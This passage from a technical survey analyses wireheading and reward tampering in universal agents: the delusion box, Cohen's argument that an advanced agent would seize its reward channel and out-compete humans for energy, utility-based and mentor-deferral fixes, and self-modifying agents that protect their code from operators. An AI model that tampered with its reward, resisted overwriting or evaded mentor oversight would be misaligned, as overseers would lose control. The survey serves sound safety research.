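Statement 4 is that the informed knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the box. This agent tries to minimize $\rho(h)$. If it orders a constant output, every world with a box produces that output, so the agent cannot rule any of them out. In the example, faked inputs can never bring $\rho(h)$ below $2^{-10}$, whereas real observations can bring it towards $2^{-1000}$, so the agent learns more by observing the world than by using the box.

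### What the four statements establish

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as proven theorems. Their most important premise, that a learning agent has explored until $P$ is as high as the argument needs, appears in a footnote, and a dogmatic prior could make it false. The informed reward seeker doesn't need this premise because it knows that the box exists, so $P = 1$ and Statement 1 follows for any $r$ below 1. It is an open question whether an agent that starts without this knowledge would explore enough to meet the premise.

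Statement 4 has the opposite limitation, because its argument covers only the informed agent. The word "consistently" also matters, because a first use of the box can be informative by ruling out all the worlds that have no box. A program that inverts every bit of the observation loses no information, because the agent knows the program and can invert the bits back.

In their discussion, Ring and Orseau extend the conclusion to the learning agent because they expect learning agents to converge to their informed variants. This is doubtful in general, since Orseau himself proved that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Convergence is more plausible for a knowledge seeker, which gains directly from exploration, but the paper does not prove it.

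They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Statement 4 is weak support for this, since an agent can leave the delusion box alone and still be useless to its designer. The agent's utility, $-\rho(h)$, does not refer to any task. Flipping a fair coin at every step would halve $\rho(h)$ each time, so the agent could score well by watching coin flips for ever. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard's reply, keeps the designer's goal but computes utility from the agent's model of the world.

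### Why an agent might look for the box

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne try to justify the assumption in the footnote. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would run an experiment to find out whether it can control its reward signal.

Cohen and Hutter summarise the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. In their example, a perfect gauge displays how good the state of the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the gauge, and the agent receives the number in the picture as its reward. Because the gauge is always right, the designer has made no mistake in defining the goal.

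The agent has to work out where its reward comes from, and two models of the world fit all its experience so far. In the gauge model, reward equals the number on the gauge, as the designer intended. In the camera model, reward equals the number that reaches the camera. (Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.) As long as nothing comes between the gauge and the camera, the models make the same predictions, so ordinary experience cannot change their relative probabilities.

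To tell the two models apart, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, because the agent's algorithm uses whatever number it receives. This result refutes the gauge model, and from then on the agent acts to maximise the number the camera records. In the terms of the earlier argument, the agent now assigns the delusion box a probability close to 1, which exceeds $1/(2-r)$ unless $r$ is also very close to 1.

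A rough calculation shows when the agent should run the experiment. Suppose it gives the camera model a probability of one in a thousand, earns 0.6 per step by doing its task, and would earn 1 per step by controlling the signal. If it looks 10,000 steps ahead, control would bring 4,000 extra units of reward, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of control is worth 4 units. The agent should then run any test that takes up less than about seven steps of work. If it looks only 44 steps ahead, the same chance is worth less than 0.02 units, so the agent should not give up even one step of work for the test.

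### The six assumptions

Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* builds on the 2022 paper. He defends each of the paper's six assumptions and considers where it might fail. Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the experiment with the sheet of paper. Assumptions 5 and 6 concern what the agent does with the result.

Assumption 1 is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does. Cohen's example is an agent that talks with a depressed patient. It could hardly do better than a human therapist unless it was at least as good at guessing what causes the depression and what might relieve it. In the Hear This Idea interview, he describes an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the early rounds to test ideas about what earns points. The assumption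 covers hypotheses about the source of reward as well as the rest of the world.

Assumption 2 is that the agent understands the benefits and drawbacks of learning and acts on them rationally. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent for which this assumption fails. The agent considers every model that still fits its experience reasonably well and judges each course of action by the model that predicts the worst outcome, which discourages it from doing anything radically new. Quantilisation, in which an agent chooses at random among high-scoring options, also avoids the assumption, though Cohen worries that it may limit what the agent can do. He thinks some developers might avoid the assumption by accident if they train their agents to stay close to human behaviour.

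Assumption 3 is that the agent does not start with a large bias against the camera model. Cohen concedes that an agent that has only ever played chess is a clear exception. It can explain its rewards by supposing that the world is a chessboard and that winning produces reward. The rival hypothesis has to include the Earth, a computer that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the result, which makes it so much more complex that a rational agent would not spend time on it. An agent that works in the real world already has to model cameras and computers, so the camera model adds little complexity.

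An interviewer on Hear This Idea asked whether designers could create such a bias on purpose, by covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that the agent would need some signal that they did not count, such as a button that an operator presses. The camera model would then become "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", and it would fit the data again. But each such exception makes the camera model more complex, and he thought it worth investigating whether designers could add enough exceptions to rule the model out.

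Assumption 4 is that the experiment is possible and that, according to both models, the agent would lose little reward by running it. Cohen argues that a very capable agent can usually find such a test, and that operators are unlikely to foresee and block every one. He accepts that the assumption is doubtful for an agent with a short horizon, as in the 44-step case above. An agent that has stopped learning is safe for a different reason, because it cannot use the result of a test. A dogmatic prior is another exception, because it can make the test look disastrous even if the gauge model and the camera model both predict little loss of reward.

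The argument from manipulation to catastrophe starts with Assumption 5, which is that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve something if no conceivable theoretical argument rules it out. Assumption 6 is that an advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win. The agent can always make it slightly more likely that the camera sees a 1 for ever by using more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. Cohen and Hutter write in The Conversation that humans would then compete with the agent for every joule of usable energy. They conclude that humans would lose and could not survive.

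To avoid Assumption 5, Cohen proposed sealing the agent in a room with its operator. The agent can act only by displaying text to the operator, and it values only the reward it receives before the door opens. It might manipulate the operator, but if the room is secure, it cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, when it can no longer receive any reward it values.

Cohen's essay also attaches probabilities to the assumptions. He allows a 10 per cent chance that every advanced agent careless developers might run violates at least one assumption. He describes his figures as deliberately optimistic. They are personal judgements, and the six assumptions are informal claims about what is likely, so the argument, like the four statements about the delusion box, is not a theorem.

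### Objections and replies

Alex Turner disputes the premise that reinforcement learning produces agents that pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward during training strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot rewarded for picking up litter develops the habit of recognising and collecting it. Turner expects that deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks, will not come to value the reward signal for its own sake.

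This objection applies to the claim that trained systems will behave like AIXI, but not to AIXI itself, which maximises expected reward by definition. Cohen replies that some tasks, such as the series of unfamiliar video games, require the agent to treat reward as evidence about what it should be doing. He argues that an agent that succeeds across a wide range of tasks must be able to do this, and that once it has the strategy, it will find that the strategy works elsewhere too. He also thinks the dispute is partly about words. Others may say that a chess program simply wants to win at chess, while Cohen would say that it is overwhelmingly biased towards the model in which reward comes from winning, but both descriptions predict the same moves.

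His reply is incomplete, because someone can learn a new game by watching the score without wanting to tamper with the scoreboard. Cohen argues that people are a poor guide here because they have innate drives that reinforcement did not teach them, whereas an agent trained only on reward has no such source of goals. That is plausible for an agent designed to maximise reward, but it assumes the point in dispute for one whose goals emerge from training. The question remained open in a later forum post, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, which notes that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner about a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms and calls for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms have reward as their target.

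A related objection appeals to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people try to maximise their number of descendants. On Hear This Idea, Cohen replied that evolution is slow and can test a behaviour only by having someone live it out. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have adapted human desires to them. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a model of the world can train an agent on imagined situations, including ones that have never occurred, and so can correct the agent if it pursues a stand-in for reward. The strength of this reply depends on whether the imagined situations include opportunities to tamper with the reward signal.

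The interviewers also asked why an agent would take over the world when it could edit the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen answered that people would notice and shut it down, so the edit alone would be a poor way to secure reward in the long run. Hutter guessed in 2012, for much the same reason, that AIXI would leave its reward alone. In the 2022 argument, the threat of shutdown gives the agent a reason to make itself secure before it does anything suspicious. The two conclusions differ because of Assumptions 5 and 6. Cohen agrees that visible tampering would be a bad plan if the agent cannot overpower the people who might switch it off.

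Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful specification would have prevented the failure. The gauge in his example is already perfect, and the failure comes from the physical channel that carries its reading to the agent. He concedes that an agent with a complete and correct model of its environment would have nothing to test. Designers can supply such a model for chess, but nobody knows how to write one for the real world.

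## Replacing the reward signal with a utility function or a learned goal

Ring and Orseau's reward seeker uses the delusion box because its goal is to maximize the reward signal it receives. Most proposed fixes give a universal agent a different goal, but the newest keeps the reward and makes the agent cautious about anything new. Some of the fixes also reintroduce a set of environment states, which AIXI was designed to work without.

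### Utility functions over histories

Dewey (2011) argues in *Learning What to Value* that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which isn't what people want. His first alternative is the observation-utility maximiser. The designer writes a utility function $U$ over histories, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a reinforcement learning agent tries to predict a reward function that it treats as a black box, whereas an observation-utility agent uses $U$ directly to evaluate the futures it considers.

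If $U$ counts the steps on which the robot chose *work*, a future in which the robot covers its sensor gets a low score, whatever the sensor would read. But if $U$ adds up the rewards in the history, the agent is AIXI again. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent also has a utility function instead of a reward, and it uses the box because its function depends only on observations. Replacing the reward with a utility function therefore helps only if the designer can write a function that gives manipulated histories a low score.

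Dewey's second design, the value learner, starts without a fixed utility function. It has a pool of candidates and a rule $P(U \mid h)$ for how strongly a history $h$ supports each one. It picks the action $a_t$ that maximises

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{<t}a_t) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\,U(h),$$

where $h$ ranges over complete lifetime histories. The designer no longer has to state the goal, but must still state what counts as evidence about it. Neither of Dewey's agents needs environment states, since histories are the only thing that $U$ and both probabilities refer to.

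Under this formula, the agent's actions influence $h$, and $h$ determines which utility function gets the most weight, so the agent may prefer actions that produce evidence for an easy goal. Armstrong (2015) studies this problem in *Motivated Value Selection*. He points out that learning values differs from learning facts, because the agent already has values while it learns new ones, and the old values affect how willing it is to learn. He claims a full solution for agents that hold a probability distribution over utility functions. Its main condition, conservation of expected ethics, is that the agent cannot expect an action to shift its beliefs about the right utility function in any particular direction.

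Even an agent that correctly identifies its goal as satisfying a person's preferences might try to change those preferences. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a drug that alters what people want. Such an agent could have a motive to administer it, because the new preferences would be easier to satisfy.

### Utility computed from a learned model

People care more about the world than about what they see of it. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) notes that giving AIXI similar concerns is difficult because AIXI's environment model contains no states to which a designer could attach values. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) reintroduces such states, but has the agent learn them.

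His agent works in two steps. First it infers a model of the environment from its history. AIXI keeps every program that fits, but Hibbard's agent selects the single most probable one,

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q),$$

where $\rho(q)$ is the prior weight of model $q$. The candidates are finite stochastic models, such as MDPs or dynamic Bayesian networks, which split the state into variables and give each a rule for how it changes. In the second step the agent computes utility on the model's internal states. It cannot see these, so it averages over every sequence of states $z$ that could lie behind its history:

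$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

In POMDP terms, the agent assigns a score to its belief about the hidden states. This score is still a function of the history, so the agent fits the history-based framework even though its goal is defined in terms of states.

The simpler of Hibbard's two examples has a hidden variable $s$ that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, and then a coin flip sets it again. At each step the agent guesses what $s$ will be at the next step, and it gets a utility of 1 if the guess is right. Normally its observation $o$ equals $s$, but the agent also has a delusion box, a switch that replaces $o$ with any value the agent chooses.

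The agent learns a model of this world during a training period. If it turns the switch on for a step or two just after $s$ has changed, and then turns it off, $o$ returns to its earlier value. Something other than $o$ must have stored that value, so the learned model has a separate variable for $s$. Hibbard defines the goal in advance as matching "the environment variable that is observed", and after training the agent binds this phrase to $s$.

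With the switch off, the agent is certain of $s$ on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, so its average utility is $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. With the switch permanently on, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. An agent that scored its guess against $o$ would instead turn on the switch, set $o$ to match its last guess, and score 1 every time.

The example doesn't show that the agent always leaves the switch alone, because one look at $s$ after each coin flip is enough. The agent could keep the switch on for the other three steps without losing anything. Hibbard acknowledges a more general form of this limit. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe. Self-delusion would deprive it only of information, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep its observations accurate.

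The main objection to a model-based utility function is that someone has to specify it before the agent has learned the model to which it applies. Hibbard argues that the difficulty depends on what the designer knows about the environment. If she knows all of it, as in chess, she can write the function directly. If she knows nothing about it, a model-based utility function is impossible. The physical world falls in between, so she can supply descriptions for the agent to match against its model. One of his examples is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which would require the agent to recognise both the man and his health. If the description matches nothing in the model, the agent fails or has to keep learning.

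Matching the goal to the wrong variable could be worse than not matching it at all. If the agent had bound its goal to $o$ instead of $s$, it would have used the switch. Hibbard says in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and more serious failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. That answers the worry about inaccurate models, but an agent with an accurate model can still match its goal to the wrong variable, because $o$ is one of the variables in this world.

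Hibbard describes his demonstration as two examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter give a short proof in the appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They split the state $s$ into an inner state $\check{s}$, such as the position on a chess board, and the condition of the agent's sensors, $d_s$. If utility depends only on $\check{s}$, then $d_s$ sums out of the expected utility, and interfering with the sensors does not by itself gain the agent anything. They also show that this can fail when utility depends on $d_s$. The function $u(s) = d_s(u'(s))$ is still a function of the state, but it scores a state by the reward the sensor would report, so an agent that maximises it will wirehead.

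### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep using reward because it lets people steer an agent without writing down a goal. In their scheme, value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function $u^*$ and tries to maximise $u^*$ itself. The model covers a single decision, in which the agent takes an action $a$ and the world enters a state $s$. A person or program that knows $u^*$ scores the state, and the agent receives $r = d_s(u^*(s))$.

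The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- $B$ describes what will happen: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of receiving reward $r$ there, broken sensors included.
- $C$ describes the goal. It gives each candidate utility function $u$ a prior probability $C(u)$, which implies a probability $C(r \mid s)$ that the correct score for $s$ is $r$.

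After receiving a reward in state $s$, the agent rules out every candidate with $u(s) \neq r$ and rescales the rest to get $C(u \mid s, r)$. The value of an action is

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u \mid s, r).$$

This alone does not change the agent's behaviour. Every remaining candidate utility function gives $s$ the score $r$, so the sum over $u$ equals $r$, and the agent still maximises expected reward. In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the agent gives probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss at $-1$ and 1/3 to one that scores it at $+1$. Both score a neutral position at 0. The agent can lose on purpose and tamper with its sensor so that it reports 1. It then treats the faked reward as proof that losing was the goal, so this plan has a value of 1, compared with 0 for an honest neutral result.

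Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent's actions. An action is consistency-preserving if, in every state it might lead to,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r.$$

The agent's probability distribution over the reward it will receive must match its distribution over the correct reward for the state. This condition is assumed to hold wherever the sensor works properly. It fails for the deliberate loss, because the agent is certain to receive a reward of 1 but assigns only a 1/3 probability to 1 being the correct reward.

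Their main result, Theorem 14, is that under this restriction the reward drops out of the value function. The proof first averages the agent's later beliefs about $u$ over the rewards it might receive. A candidate $u$ survives only if the reward turns out to be $u(s)$, which the agent expects with probability $B(u(s) \mid s)$. Rescaling then raises the candidate's probability to $C(u)/C(u(s) \mid s)$. After any other reward its probability is 0, so the average is

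$$B(u(s) \mid s) \times \frac{C(u)}{C(u(s) \mid s)} = C(u),$$

because the condition makes $B(u(s) \mid s)$ and $C(u(s) \mid s)$ equal.

This is a version of Armstrong's condition. The agent expects to learn something, but it cannot expect to learn anything in particular. Substituting the result into $V(a)$ gives

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The agent now judges states by its current beliefs about the goal. Losing the chess game is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

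The theorem removes the motive to wirehead, but some manipulations are still consistency-preserving. In the neutral position, both candidates predict a reward of 0, so an action that reaches this position and jams the sensor at 0 is consistency-preserving. Everitt and Hutter say that jamming the sensor at 0 is also consistency-preserving when the agent loses, but this conflicts with their definition, since both candidates rule out a reward of 0 in that case.

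They tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states. Each state combined one of five inner states with one of four sensor settings, which reported the reward correctly, reversed its sign, always reported $-3$ or always reported $3$. The model had seven possible rewards, from $-3$ to $3$, and ten candidate utility functions. The agent could move directly to any state. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state whose sensor reported $3$. The restricted agent first worked out $C$ from $B$, using two states where the designers knew the sensor was accurate. Under most parameter settings, its permitted actions led only to states with an accurate sensor.

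This checks the algebra more than it tests the assumptions, because Everitt and Hutter built $B$ from a prior over the same ten utility functions and a correct description of each sensor setting, which guaranteed that a consistent $C$ existed. They leave open whether an approximate match would be enough when no exact one exists.

The model also has explicit states and a single step, so it is much closer to a finite MDP than to AIXI. Each utility function takes a state as its argument, but the designer doesn't have to say which states involve a broken sensor. Everitt and Hutter name extending the model to many steps as the natural next problem. The extension needs care, because an agent that maximised $\sum_u C_t(u)u(s)$ with updated beliefs $C_t$ at each step would change its goal whenever it learned something. It would then have a reason to avoid learning, so that its future self kept its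 present goal. To prevent this, they designed their agent to value states by its future beliefs, but they proved the result only for one step.

The restriction would also be a problem for an agent with AIXI's broad prior, because it applies to every state that an action might lead to, however improbable. If the agent gives even a tiny probability to its sensor failing after each action, the restriction may rule out every action. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the condition could hold only on average.

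### General utility functions for AIXI

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter return to histories without states and replace AIXI's discounted sum of rewards with any continuous utility function $u$ over histories. Continuity means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. For example, if the agent gets $1 - 1/t$ for first pressing a button at step $t$, waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing is worst.

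This generalisation raises a question that AIXI's usual definition hides. Some programs in the mixture print percepts for a while and then stop. No algorithm can filter them out, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. Writing $x$ for a history and $y$ for one possible next step, the missing probability is

$$L_\nu(x) = \nu(x) - \sum_{y} \nu(xy).$$

If the hypothesis is interpreted literally, the percepts stop because the agent dies, and $L_\nu(x)$ is the probability of dying after $x$. The designer must then assign a utility to each history that ends early. Under the other interpretation, the hypothesis fails to predict what comes next, and the agent knows nothing about how its life continues. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral for this case, which generalizes expectation to non-additive probabilities. In this setting, it assigns the missing probability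 to the worst possible continuation.

The two readings can lead to opposite choices. In one example from the paper, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. With discount weights $2^{-t}$, always taking action 1 has value 1. If the end of the percepts means death, always taking action 2 has value 2/3, so the agent should take action 1. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 per step, because 1 is the lowest reward in this example. Action 2 then has value 4/3, so it is the better choice.

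The difference disappears when the smallest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then gives reward 0 forever, which has the same value as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in this case the Choquet integral equals AIXI's usual value function. They also prove that an algorithm can approximate this value from below for suitable utility functions. They call their analysis exploratory.

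None of their theorems concerns reward manipulation. To motivate user-specified goals, they cite the argument that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards its creators gave it, but they do not say which goals would be safe. Their class of utility functions includes the sum of rewards, a count of the robot's *work* actions, and a discounted sum of Hibbard's model-based utilities. An agent maximizing the sum of rewards would cover its sensor if it knew the effect, while an agent maximizing the count of *work* actions would not.

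### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps the reward signal but changes which outcomes the agent believes are possible. It also lets one or more trusted policies, called mentors, take over when the agent expects a bad outcome. A mentor may be a human operator or another AI system.

In the true environment all rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a very low reward $-L$, say $-1000$. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent assigns a low probability to $-L$ as long as things go on as before, but its beliefs still allow that an unfamiliar action could cause it. The agent has little to gain from such an action and a lot to lose. Values range from $-L$ to 1, and whenever the highest value the agent expects from any policy falls to $-1$ or below, it lets a mentor choose the next action. At random times it also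 follows a mentor for a longer stretch to learn from it.

Suppose that $E$ is an event that one can recognise from the history, such as the first use of the sensor cover. The agent's mixture contains worlds that match its experience up to $E$ and pay $-L$ forever afterwards. No observation before $E$ can refute them, and if a program of $K(E)$ bits can recognise $E$, they have a relative weight of at least about $2^{-K(E)}$, up to a constant factor. If $p$ is the probability of such a world once $E$ has happened, the agent's expected value is at most

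$$p(-L) + (1-p) = 1 - (L+1)\,p,$$

which is $-1$ or lower once $p \ge 2/(L+1)$. For $L = 1000$ this takes a probability of only about 0.002. An action that triggers $E$ then has a value of $-1$ or below, so the agent either has a better action or hands over to a mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L \ge 2^{K(E)+c}$, for a constant $c$ that does not depend on $E$, the reward-maximising part of the agent never triggers $E$ before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles the required $L$. The mechanism resembles a dogmatic prior, which also keeps an agent to familiar behaviour through the prospect of disaster, but here the effect comes from the size of the penalty, and the prior can be ordinary.

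They also bound the cost. The expected number of steps on which the agent defers out of worry is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

over its whole life, where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L = 1000$ and an environment that takes 20 bits to describe, this is about 139,000 steps. Random visits to a mentor begin with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$ and slowly get longer. With the same $\gamma$, they take up almost a fifth of the agent's time after a million steps and about 3 per cent after a billion.

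The number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ over $T$ steps, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. Cohen and Hutter's earlier pessimistic agent had only an asymptotic guarantee, without a rate. The new rate is still very slow. With the numbers above and a single mentor, the explicit bound on the agent's total squared shortfall is no better than the trivial bound until $T$ reaches about $2 \times 10^{23}$.

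This result covers some reward manipulation without needing environment states. "The robot has just used the cover" is a very short description, so if $L$ is large enough and the mentor never uses the cover, the robot never uses it either. This holds even if the cover would jam permanently, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent has to try it eventually. Ebtekar and Cohen claim more broadly that their design prevents catastrophic instances of reward hacking, because a mentor takes control as soon as a simple catastrophic event occurs and can shut the agent down.

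The protection depends on the manipulation being new, simple to describe and visible in the history. An agent that gradually won over its operator through ordinary-looking messages might never cause an event that is simple to describe. The guarantee also weakens with repetition. If a mentor sometimes covers the sensor for cleaning, covering it is no longer new, and after enough repetitions the agent may start covering the sensor itself, since it still maximises the reward it receives.

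Ebtekar and Cohen list further limits. The agent is incomputable. It cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it may also avoid harmless actions and achievements beyond its mentors. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent could be unable to stop the successor.

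## Proofs about agents that can modify themselves

A well-chosen goal helps the designer only while the agent keeps it. Hibbard's model-based utility function gives an agent a reason not to delude itself, but an agent that can edit its own program might replace that function with one that rewards delusion. The standard model excludes this possibility because nothing in it can change the agent's policy. Theorists have dropped that restriction either by putting the agent's code inside the environment or by letting each action choose the policy or utility function the agent will use next.

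### Code that the environment can read and write

Ring and Orseau put the code inside the environment in two papers from 2011. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, the environment can read the code. In the delusion-box paper it can also overwrite the code, although an external device with unlimited speed still runs it. An action now has three parts, and the agent receives two things in return:

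$$a_t = \langle d_t,\, a^e_t,\, c'_t \rangle, \qquad o_t = \langle o''_t,\, c_t \rangle .$$

The box program $d_t$ and the inner action $a^e_t$ work as before, and $c'_t$ is the code the agent proposes as its own next code. The agent receives an observation $o''_t$ and the code $c_t$ that will actually run, which may differ from $c'_t$.

The survival agent has utility 1 at each step where $c_t$ equals its original code $c_0$, and 0 otherwise. According to Statement 5, it will stop exploring in some environments. In one such environment, action 1 is harmless and action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step, then restores it. Once the agent finds this environment probable enough, it never takes action 0 again. If it expects action 0 to remove one step of survival in this environment and add 50 steps in others, it stops taking action 0 when the probability of this environment reaches 50/51,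 or about 0.98. The world may later change so that action 0 would save the agent's code, but the agent will never find out. Orseau had used the same technique to prove that AIXI stops exploring.

Statement 6 compares the survival agent with a reward seeker that has a delusion box, in a special case with two conditions:

- Only two programs can ever run. One is the agent's original code. The other is a "simpleton" that always takes the same inner action, makes the delusion box output 0, and proposes itself again.
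- The observation has room for everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, so the agent can fake its reward without losing information.

Under these conditions, Ring and Orseau argue, the informed reward seeker behaves exactly like the informed survival agent. Both look equally far ahead, so it is enough to show that their utilities agree. While the original code runs, an optimal reward seeker makes the box report 1. Once the simpleton runs, the reward is 0. Therefore

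$$r_t = 1 \iff c_{t-1} = c_0,$$

and the agent's total reward is the number of steps for which its original code has run. (The survival agent's definition uses $c_t$ instead of $c_{t-1}$, a difference of one step that the argument ignores.)

Suppose the robot from the running example has a full delusion box and looks 100 steps ahead. Work no longer affects its reward directly. If an operator overwrites an idle robot with 1 per cent probability per step, idling is worth about 63 units of reward, while locking the operator out would be worth 100. Working would also be worth 100 if it reliably kept the operator away, so the robot might work only to protect its code.

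The equivalence fails if a third program is possible. If the operator installs a corrected version of the robot's code that still fakes the reward, the reward seeker loses nothing, but the survival agent loses all its future utility. Ring and Orseau believe that their special case has a more general meaning, but this depends on replacement programs receiving less reward than the original. As with the earlier statements, it is doubtful that the result extends to learning agents.

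The other agents face a conflict between faking their inputs and watching for danger. A goal seeker may first look for a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Or it may pursue its goal honestly if the inner environment is not too dangerous. A prediction seeker that uses the box cannot see threats to its code, but watching for them would cause prediction errors.

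Statement 7 is that the knowledge seeker does not reduce to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue this through a simpler agent that gets utility 1 whenever its input surprises it. If a modified agent receives only predictable inputs, a surprise implies that the code is intact. But intact code does not guarantee a surprise, so this agent's utility function differs from the survival agent's. The argument does not prove the statement, because it concerns a simpler agent than the knowledge seeker and because agents with different utility functions can still choose the same actions.

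### Actions that name the next policy

The self-modification model of Everitt and colleagues, published in 2016, leaves the environment out of it. Only the agent changes the agent. Each action has the form

$$a_t = (\check a_t,\, p_{t+1}),$$

where $\check a_t$ is an ordinary act in the world and $p_{t+1}$ is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. A function $\iota$ translates names into policies, much as an interpreter turns a string of code into behaviour. An agent that does not want to change simply names its present policy again.

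The model needs names because a policy's possible outputs cannot include every policy. A diagonal argument shows that any naming scheme leaves some policies out. For each name $p$, pick a history $h_p$ in which the agent chose $p$ at the first step, so that different names give different histories. Define a policy $\delta$ that, after each $h_p$, takes some action other than the one $\iota(p)$ would take. Then $\delta$ differs from each named policy $\iota(p)$ after $h_p$, so it has no name. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion by counting. If every policy were available as an action, the set $\Pi$ of policies would have to satisfy $|\Pi| > 2^{|\Pi|} > |\Pi|$, which is impossible.

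A missing name for the best policy never has to make an agent do worse. Adding a name changes the set of actions, and therefore the set of policies, but Everitt and colleagues show that one can always add a name for a policy that is optimal even after this change. That policy takes the best world action at every step and then names itself.

In a second version of the model, the action selects a utility function $u_{t+1}$, and the agent's next policy is optimal for that function. In the standard setting, this is no more restrictive than choosing a policy directly, because every policy is optimal for the utility function that gives 1 if the last action agreed with the policy and 0 otherwise.

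Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in either version. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard algorithms for MDPs, keep a table of estimated action values and change their behaviour as the table changes. The table is itself a function of the history, so Everitt and colleagues treat the whole algorithm as one fixed policy from histories to actions. A robot would modify its policy if it rewrote the learning algorithm or, as in their example of a Mars rover, drove into a rock and damaged its computer. (A later gridworld gives a learner a milder version of this choice, with whisky that makes its subsequent actions random.)

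### Three ways to value the future

Whether an agent changes itself depends on how it evaluates a future in which it has changed. Two details matter, namely which utility function scores that future and which policy the agent expects to be acting in it. Let $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$ be an expectation that assumes the present policy will choose all later actions, whatever the agent installs. Let $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$ be one in which each installed policy takes over as it really would. With discount factor $\gamma$, the three value functions are

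$$Q^{\text{he}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_{1:k})\right], \quad
Q^{\text{ig}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_{1:k})\right], \quad
Q^{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_{1:k})\right].$$

The hedonistic agent ("he") scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent ("ig") uses its current utility function but overlooks how a modification will affect its later actions. The realistic agent ("re") also uses its current utility function but predicts its later actions correctly. Work on MDPs with a changeable reward function makes a related distinction between agents that are aware of time inconsistency and agents that are not.

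The chess player introduced earlier can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose strong play earns an average of 0.5 per step, careless play earns 0.1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent makes a strong move and changes its utility function in the same step, which the model allows. Afterwards it has no preference between moves, and we assume it plays carelessly.

| Agent | Value of never modifying | Value of switching to constant utility 1 |
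|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The realistic figure is $0.5 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.4$, since all the steps after the first have a total weight of 9.

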